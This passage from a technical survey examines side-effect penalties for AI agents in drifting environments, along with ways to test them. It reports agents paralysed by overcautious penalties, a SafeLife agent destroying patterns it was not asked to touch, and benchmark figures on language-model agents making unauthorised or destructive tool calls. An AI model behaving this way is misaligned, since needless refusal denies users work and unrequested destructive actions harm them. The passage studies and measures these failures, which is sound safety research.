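The proof's four main assumptions are that the baseline action never does harm, every other candidate action has a penalty above zero, the agent sees each loss exactly and immediately, and there are finitely many states and actions. Overman and Bayati show that some of these can be relaxed. It is enough for every harmful action to have a penalty of at least some $\kappa > 0$. A weight of $B/\kappa$ is then safe, where $B$ is the most utility any action can gain over the baseline. If losses arrive up to $D$ steps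 late, the bound grows by $D/n$. Unbiased random errors in the observed losses average out, but biased errors can permanently raise the average loss by up to their size.

The bound is useful in a world with drift because it holds for any sequence of states, even one chosen by an adversary. The paper assumes a single transition function, but the proof does not depend on that assumption, so the argument also covers rules that change, provided that one threshold $\bar\lambda$ is high enough for all of them. Drift can raise that threshold a lot. In the example of the act worth 1, the threshold rises from 2 to 10 when the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the weight is 3 at that point and each repetition does harm, the agent performs the act 74 times before the weight reaches 10 and stops it. If the penalty falls to zero, as it did for the robot at the door that would lock overnight, no weight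 is high enough to stop the act.

Drift gives a reason to keep AUP's scale even when the weight adjusts itself. Suppose drift halves the value of every option but the act does the same harm. Without the scale, the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the weight must rise from 2 to 4, which takes 22 harmful acts. With the scale, the penalty doesn't change and the agent keeps refusing. When options close, though, the scale raises the penalty and the weight has to come down. It falls by only 0.005 a step, so an agent whose weight is 2 too high stays too cautious for 400 steps.

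The update also sets no lower limit on the weight. In a long calm period the weight falls below zero, and the penalty becomes a reward for departing from the baseline. Overman and Bayati add a floor at zero in one of their experiments, and the bound still holds by the same argument. Even with the floor, a long calm period reduces the penalty to zero, so the agent is least cautious when the first dangerous change arrives.

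### The seasonal gridworld

Overman and Bayati compared the adaptive weight with a fixed one in their seasonal gridworld. Eight animal species live on a 10 by 12 grid, and the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one. It can move up, down, left or right, or stay in place, and staying is the baseline action. The temperature rises and falls over a 50-step cycle. New animals appear more often when it is warm, while the death rate is constant. The agent sees the animals but not the temperature.

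An action's utility is higher the closer it brings the agent to the goal, with a bonus of 10 for arriving. Its harm is the number of animals in the cell where the agent ends up, and its loss is 1 if that number is above zero. The overseers are eight auxiliary value functions, one per species, which Overman and Bayati computed with a discount of 0.99. Both agents use the same penalty, but one gives it a fixed weight of 0.2, while the other adjusts the weight towards a target average loss of 0.225, meaning harm in 22.5% of steps.

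The experimenters compared the agents' behaviour by advancing the world to summer or winter, recording where the animals were, and running both agents from the same corner for 70 steps.

| Season | Agent | Total harm | Longest wait (steps) | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Fixed weight | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer | Adaptive weight | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter | Fixed weight | 19 | 33 | 19 |
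| Winter | Adaptive weight | 55 | 12 | 36 |

In summer the fixed weight caused more harm and longer waits. In winter it kept the agent waiting for up to 33 steps in a row. The shortest path between the two corners enters 20 new cells, so an agent that visited only 19 cells cannot have arrived. This looks like paralysis, at least for the length of the run.

The experimenters also ran each setting for five episodes of 1,000 steps. The fixed weight led to harm in 22.5% of steps and the adaptive weight in 22.9%. Despite these similar rates, the adaptive agent collected a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed-weight agent. Its rate of harm also varied much less between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points compared with 1.3.

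That is good evidence that an adaptive weight can hold a rate of harm steady through a cycle. It is much weaker evidence about reachability, because the season changes how much harm a move does but not what the agent can undo. A designer worried about a bridge closing can't learn from this world whether the weight would rise before the robot crossed.

The comparison by season is also small, with one snapshot for each season and no measure of spread. The paper defines summer and winter as a quarter of the cycle each, about 12 steps, but the runs lasted 70 steps. Either the experimenters kept the season fixed, so nothing drifted during the run, or each run went through more than a full cycle and the labels describe only its start.

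In winter, the adaptive agent did almost three times as much harm as the fixed agent. Overman and Bayati defend this as the right trade-off, since cells hold fewer animals in winter and the agent gains more reward by exploring. But the harm figure counts animals, so it already reflects their lower density. Over both seasons, the adaptive agent's total harm was 116 and the fixed agent's was 107. The update rule lowers the penalty weight whenever harm is rarer than the target, which allows the agent to do more harm in a safe season. And because the loss is 1 whether the agent harms one animal or several, the rule controls how often harm occurs but doesn't limit how many animals are harmed each time.

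The fixed-weight agent is also a weaker comparison than the original AUP, because its penalty isn't divided by a scale. The experiment doesn't show whether scaling would have corrected some of the seasonal error without any adaptation. The usual scale would have needed changes here, since it requires positive auxiliary rewards and these are all negative.

### Harm that happens only once

CCO adjusts the penalty's weight in response to losses, so it suits harms that are frequent and small enough to tolerate a few while the weight adjusts. Overman and Bayati prove that a slow start is sometimes unavoidable. In their construction, a harmful action gains some utility $G$ over the baseline and has a penalty of 1, and the weight starts at zero. The agent repeats the action until the weight reaches $G$. With $G = 2$, a step size of 0.1 and a target of 5%, that takes 22 harmful actions in a row.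 If the first one destroys the only bridge, the weight increases too late to prevent the harm.

A long-run average also gives little weight to a single disaster. One loss in 10,000 steps is a rate of 0.01%, which meets any practical target. The paper states that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be combined with monitoring of individual actions. The same problem arises with any irreversible loss that each robot can suffer only once, even if the loss is not catastrophic or rare across a fleet of robots.

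It is also unclear how to record such a loss. If a robot is stranded across a river and the designer counts this as a single loss, the weight rises by 0.095 and returns to its previous value after 19 harmless steps. Counting a loss for every step the robot remains stranded makes the weight rise each time, although nothing the robot does can help any more.

The problem is worse when losses are delayed. In the earlier example, a deleted file becomes unrecoverable after 30 days, so an agent that deletes one file a day has deleted about 30 before the first loss reaches the update rule. The delay adds only $30/n$ to the bound, which is negligible after a few thousand steps, even though the 30 files are lost.

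The designer could apply the method to irreversible harm by counting near misses, recording a loss whenever an action lowers the forward-looking chance of getting home below 90%, whether or not the robot ends up stranded. Near misses are more frequent than strandings, so the weight can rise before a stranding happens. This works only if the forecast reflects the danger. With a frozen estimate, the designer would record no near miss at the door that locks tonight.

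For the largest losses, it may be better not to rely on a weight. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback, especially where it conflicts with a high task reward. The agent would then ask before taking a high-penalty action, however large the reward. The designer still has to set the penalty level at which the agent asks, and drift can make that level wrong too. But if the agent asks too often, it only wastes people's time, and the designer can tell from their answers that the level is too low.

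### When the no-op does harm

The bound for CCO fails if the baseline action is itself harmful, as with the greenhouse robot whose vent motor has failed. Suppose idling now does harm in 20% of steps and the target is 5%. Once the weight is high enough that the robot always idles, it changes on average by

$$\eta(0.20 - 0.05) = 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.015$$

per step. After 1,000 steps it has risen by 15, and it goes on rising without limit. Each increase makes every alternative to idling more expensive. The robot is held to the harmful no-op even if opening the vents by hand would do harm in only 1% of steps.

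The seasonal gridworld seems to break the same assumption. Harm there is the number of animals in the cell where the agent ends up, and new animals can appear in the agent's cell even if it stays put. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiment, although the measured rate was close to the target.

A baseline that does a little harm is tolerable. The general theorem behind CCO requires only that the average loss over any window of a fixed number of steps stays at or below the target when the weight is above some value. A no-op that does harm in at most one of any 20 consecutive steps would satisfy a 5% target.

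Nor does a harmful no-op always trap the agent. Suppose the greenhouse robot has three choices:

| Choice | Utility | Penalty | Steps with harm | Average change in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 2 | 1 | 50% | +0.045 |
| Work carefully | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1% | −0.004 |
| Stand idle | 0 | 0 | 20% | +0.015 |

The robot rushes when the weight is below 1, works carefully between 1 and 3, and stands idle at 3 or above. If the weight starts low, it rises to about 1 and stays near there, because rushing raises it and careful work lowers it. The robot therefore mostly works carefully, and the method succeeds.

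Now a heatwave arrives, and for 45 steps half of everything the robot does ends in harm, however carefully it works. The weight climbs by 0.045 a step, from 1 to just over 3, and the robot stops. When the heatwave ends, careful work is as safe as before, but the robot is now idle, idling does harm in 20% of steps, and the weight keeps rising. A temporary change has caused permanent paralysis, and the robot will stay idle until somebody resets the weight. (This is a calculation from the update rule, and nobody appears to have tested it.)

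Overman and Bayati avoid part of the problem in another experiment, which uses text adventure games where some choices are unethical and every option may be harmful. They count only excess violations, which are the violations in the chosen action minus those in the least harmful action available. They also use that action as the baseline, because the games lack a no-op. In one game, with targets of 5% and 10%, the measured rates over 100 steps were 6.2% and 10.9%, compared with 21.5% for an agent without a penalty.

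The greenhouse robot needs both changes. If the designer switches to excess harm but keeps idling as the baseline, idling still has an excess of about 19 percentage points over careful work, and the weight still rises by 0.014 a step. If careful work also becomes the baseline, a high weight makes the robot work carefully, as the designer wants. However, this requires estimating the harm of every available action. In the games, a language model did this by reading the text of each choice. In a greenhouse, the estimates would come from experience under the old dynamics, so after a change they could lead the designer to choose the wrong baseline.

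Under the theorem's assumptions, the weight never exceeds $\bar\lambda + \eta$, which is 3.1 for the greenhouse robot, so a higher value means that something has changed. If the robot is idle while losses continue, the no-op has become unsafe. If it is still acting, drift has moved the threshold by lowering the penalty for some action or raising that action's utility. If the designer has the robot call a person when the weight exceeds this bound, that person would learn of the problem in the greenhouse within a few steps of the robot's stopping.

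## Testing whether a penalty is too weak or paralysing

A weight climbing past its bound is a warning sign, but it appears only once the robot is at work in the greenhouse. A reviewer would rather find the problem beforehand in a simulator, where they write the future rule and so know it exactly. There seems to be no standard test for this. The procedure below follows from the definitions of the penalties and borrows a few techniques from published benchmarks.

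### Matched environments and paired runs

Start with one small environment that contains an errand, a place the agent may not be able to get back from, and something that changes by itself. Then build versions of it that differ only in their drift:

- no drift, once with the way back open and once with it shut;
- a way back that closes;
- a way back that opens;
- a way back that opens and closes in a cycle;
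- a way back that closes because of something the agent does.

The layout, the reward and the penalty's weight stay the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the drift.

In each version, a reviewer can run the agent alongside a copy that only ever takes the no-op, giving both the same random draws, attached to events as described for the baseline. The two runs should be identical until the agent first takes an action other than the no-op. If they differ earlier, the random draws no longer match, and every later comparison contains noise. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pairing to test tool-using agents. It runs each task twice with identical seeds, once normally and once with a fault, and confirms that the two runs match until the fault.

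The test computes the penalty twice at each step, using the same formula. The quoted penalty uses the agent's model, and the true penalty uses the simulator's real schedule. If a route closes at random, the true penalty uses the real probability of closure, because an agent should not be blamed for bad luck.

Both figures are needed for every action the agent could take, including the ones it declines. An agent that refuses an errand never incurs the penalty that deterred it, so a log of incurred penalties is blank in exactly the runs where the agent was paralysed.

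Running the same agent with a penalty weight of zero also helps. A reviewer should call the agent paralysed only where it finishes the errand without the penalty. UndoBench's main measure has a similar condition. It counts recovery from a fault only in pairs where the agent completes the task without the fault, so that an agent that simply can't do the task isn't counted as failing to recover.

### What to measure

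Let $s_T$ be the agent's state at the end of the run, $s'_T$ the state of the do-nothing copy, and $R_T$ reachability under the true future rule. The lasting loss of a target $y$ is

$$L_y = \max\big(R_T(s'_T; y) - R_T(s_T; y),\, 0\big).$$

Five measures cover both kinds of failure.

- Lasting losses left uncharged. Let $c_y$ be the total unweighted penalty that the agent incurred for $y$. Average $L_y$ and $c_y$ over all runs of one version, then average $\max(L_y - c_y, 0)$ over the targets. (The initial inaction baseline repeats its charge at every step, so there $c_y$ should be the largest charge at any one step.)
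- Charges for harmless acts. This is the average quoted penalty over all available actions, other than the no-op, whose true penalty is zero.
- Interventions in outside events. Remove the task reward, as in the definition of an interference incentive, run the agent again, and count the events that happen in only one of the two runs.
- Idle time. Count the no-ops beyond those the same agent takes when it gets the true penalty. A robot that waits for the tide to go out is not paralysed.
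- Task completion, including how long it took.

For AUP, auxiliary values replace reachabilities in these formulas, before the division by the scale.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns that, with tool-using agents, a final state can look correct and hide an extra irreversible action. Comparing final states can miss such an action, but a list of what the agent did guards against this.

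Another check needs no reachability calculation. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) treats avoiding side effects as a game in which the agent learns the real objective only later. A reviewer can run this test by giving the agent a new task at the end of the run and recording whether the agent can still do it. If the dynamics drift, the reviewer should also vary when the new task is given, since a task across a causeway is possible at low tide but not at high tide.

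### From symptom to cause

The same outward behaviour can have several causes, and most of them have different remedies.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle after a route has reopened | Out-of-date estimate | Give the agent the current rule and see whether it goes | Scheduled trials, or a person who reports changes |
| Idle while a route is about to reopen | Frozen reachability | Compare quoted and true penalties | Forward-looking reachability |
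| Leaves just before the way back closes | Frozen reachability | Compare quoted and true penalties | Forward-looking reachability |
| Stranded although the forecast was right | Stepwise baseline, which misses exposure | See whether the do-nothing copy kept the option | Charge for changes in the loss against initial inaction |
| Waits, then destroys a decaying option | The penalty falls as the option decays | See whether the option also decays in the copy's run | None if it does; inaction rollouts if the agent caused the decay |
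| Holds a door open with no task to do | Starting-state baseline, separate random draws, or a wrong model of inaction | See whether the no-op has a penalty above zero | Inaction baseline with shared draws and a corrected model |
| Undoes its own finished task | Initial inaction baseline | Rerun with the stepwise baseline | Reward for every step the result lasts |
| Refuses repairs as conditions get worse | AUP counts gains, and its scale has shrunk | Rerun with only losses counted | Count only losses for roads and equipment |
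| Idle for good after a bad spell | An adaptive weight keeps rising because the no-op does harm | Watch the weight while the agent is idle | A safer default action, and a reset of the weight |

### One row as a full test

A reviewer who sees a robot stand idle after a door has been unlocked can run a full test under the stepwise baseline using only the two-room example from the beginning. The errand in room B is worth 3, and the penalty weight is 10. The door always lets the robot into B, and only the way back varies. A run lasts 20 steps, and the reward shrinks slightly with time, so the robot goes to B as soon as the penalty allows.

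| Way back from B | True penalty for crossing at step 0 | Frozen penalty at step 0 | Robot with the frozen penalty | Robot with the forward-looking penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 0 | 0 | Crosses at once | Crosses at once |
| Never open | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stays | Stays |
| Opens at step 5 | 0 | 0.5 | Waits 5 steps, then crosses | Crosses at once |
| Open at step 0, locked from step 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Crosses and is stranded | Stays |
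| Locked for 5 steps, open for 5, and so on | 0 | 0.5 | Waits 5 steps, then crosses | Crosses at once |
| Breaks when the robot goes through | 0.5 | 0 | Crosses and is stranded | Stays, if the forecast includes the break |

(These are the results to expect from the definitions. Nobody appears to have run the test.)

In the version where the door opens at step 5, the reviewer can use the length of the wait to help identify the cause. A robot with a forward-looking penalty does not wait. A robot with a frozen penalty and an up-to-date model of the present waits 5 steps, because the door is open under the current rule from step 5 onward. A robot that relies on an old estimate waits all 20 steps. If the robot is still idle after the door has opened, a frozen penalty alone does not explain it, and the reviewer should suspect the estimate. The reviewer can confirm this by giving the robot the current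 rule. If it then leaves at once, the estimate was out of date. If it also stays put when the way back is always open, drift is not the cause.

The waits matter more if the errand has a deadline. If the deadline were step 3, the robot with the frozen penalty would lose the reward altogether.

The version where the door locks at step 1 and the version where the robot breaks it look the same from inside room B. They differ in the do-nothing copy, where the door locks in the first version and stays open in the second.

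This test also shows that an average can hide failures in both directions. Over the six versions, the frozen and true penalties for crossing at step 0 both average 0.25, but the frozen penalty is 0.5 too high in two versions and 0.5 too low in two others. Task completion is even more misleading, because a reviewer who looked at it alone would choose the frozen penalty, which lets the robot finish the errand in five of the six versions but strands it in two. The forward-looking penalty lets it finish in only three. In the seasonal gridworld, the overall rates of harm likewise hid the differences between summer and winter. The reviewer should report every measure separately for each version, and should never offset penalties that are too high against ones that are too low.

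Adding a door that locks at step 10 is a useful test for exposure. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot crosses without a penalty in either case, and if it is still in B when the door locks, a loss of 0.5 goes unpenalised.

Testing under random drift takes many runs. If a route has a 5% chance of closing during a run, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it close at least once. Extra seeds are no substitute for extra layouts. Sah and colleagues ran 20 seeds on each of 12 test tasks, and they note that the repeats reduce the noise within a task but add no independent tasks. In their main study, one recovery method beat plain retrying by 10.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 24.

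### SafeLife

SafeLife, the game in which AUP agents had to spare green patterns that were not part of their reward, already scored agents against a world that changes by itself. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built the game on the rule that a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three.

To score side effects, the game runs the initial board without the agent for as many steps as the episode lasted. Some levels contain spawners, which create new cells at random, so a single board would be a poor reference. The game therefore samples the next 1,000 boards, and does the same after the agent's own run. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that running past the end of the episode also gives the board time to settle. From each set of samples, the game computes how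 often each square holds each kind of cell. The score is the earth-mover distance between the two resulting maps, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell a short way therefore adds little to the score, while creating or destroying one incurs the full penalty.

Two runs of a level with spawners differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells even when the agent does nothing in both, purely because of random sampling. A reviewer who cannot use the same random draws in both runs should measure this difference first and ignore differences of that size.

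Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. The table shows the results on levels where the agent must remove red cells while spawners produce yellow ones. All figures except the length are fractions of the maximum.

| Penalty weight | Task performance | Green side effects | Yellow side effects | Average length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
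| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 988 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 998 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1,001 |

Side effects on the green cells fall steadily as the penalty weight rises, but the agent does not become steadily safer. At a weight of 0.5, it spends the episode destroying the new yellow patterns to return the board to its starting state, which is large-scale interference. At 1.5, both side-effect scores are close to their lowest possible values because the agent has almost stopped working.

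In the navigation levels, where the agent only has to reach an exit, a penalty weight of 0.1 cut completion from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects. But even the unpenalised agent had trouble, since it had no memory and got caught in loops. A low completion rate therefore has to be compared with the rate at a weight of zero to tell whether the penalty caused it.

When Turner and colleagues tested AUP on the task with spawners in 2020, their agent finished in 67% of the time an agent without a penalty took, so it did not reduce side effects by standing idle. An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned nothing on this task and wandered about. These results are limited as a test for interference and drift. The side-effect score covered only the green cells, so it would not have counted attacks on yellow ones. The experimenters also scored the agents only on the agents' training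 levels.

SafeLife's rules do not drift. Spawners make the board unpredictable, but they and the rule for the birth and death of cells work the same way at every step. A reviewer could add drift by changing the number of neighbours a cell needs to come alive, halfway through an episode and without notice. The scoring would also have to change, because its 1,000 boards come from successive steps of one run, and a rule change partway through would mix boards from before and after. It would be better to run many copies with different random draws and compare them all at the same step.

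### Tests of tool-using agents

Several groups in 2026 have scored irreversible or unwanted actions by language-model agents that operate software. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) adds such a score to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models call functions in simulated services. Kovalenko and Redchych ran all 128 functions and compared the state before and after each call. They found that 49 functions changed the state, and they count 24 of these as destructive because they delete data, reach other people, move money or act on the physical world. When they replayed logged conversations from 11 open models, the leading model lost 14.5 points for destructive calls that nobody had asked for.

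The original leaderboard also fails models that stop to ask permission, because its scripted user never answers. Its scores therefore can't distinguish a cautious model from a paralysed one. With a user who does answer, the models that ask regained up to four points. The labels for each function are fixed. A designer could repeat the state comparison after a software update because it is automatic, but people and language models judged which changes are destructive.

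*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports 2,211 runs by 11 models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The benchmark checks whether the user authorised a change, not whether it can be undone, so an unrequested comment counts as a violation even if anyone could delete it.

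UndoBench comes closer to measuring what an agent can put right. In its main study, an action succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent does not know whether to try again. Two small open models completed the tasks in 83.5% of runs without the fault, but in those cases they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply retried produced a duplicate effect, such as a second payment, in 53.3% of trials.

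Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. On four tasks with two commercial models, plain retrying led to recovery in 77% of cases when the fault came before the change, 0% when it came during the change, and 43% when it came afterwards. An overall average would have hidden this difference. Although each tool's effect is labelled reversible, compensatable or irreversible, the benchmark varies when the fault occurs, not whether an action can be undone.

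The recovery experiments in *Can You Undo It?* include the nearest thing to drift. In one, an agent edits a file, somebody else edits it afterwards, and the test harness then tries to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved that work in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged in the four where they were on the same line. In another experiment, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. What an undo command restores can therefore depend on later events and on the software. The classification allows each tool's record to state a time limit for undoing, but the paper lists expiring backups, changed permissions and revoked access as untested.

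Other work also treats the ability to undo actions as fixed in advance or always available. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by reversibility and assigns each task a ratio that is known before the agent starts. *POLAR* checks a planned sequence of tool calls against the current state without simulating the complete state that would follow. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives agents a rollback tool and reminds them at every step that they may use it, and *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment from checkpoints. But the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability in agents with lasting memory, and finds that reversing outside effects, such as payments, is even rarer.

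None of these evaluations appears to let the ability to undo an action expire or return during a run. One that does may exist, since agent-safety benchmarks have grown from two in 2023 to a large and fragmented field by early 2026, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). A reviewer could easily add such a test by giving a payment tool a cancel function that works for ten steps and then stops, building an otherwise identical version in which the function starts to work only after ten steps, and running the same agent on both.
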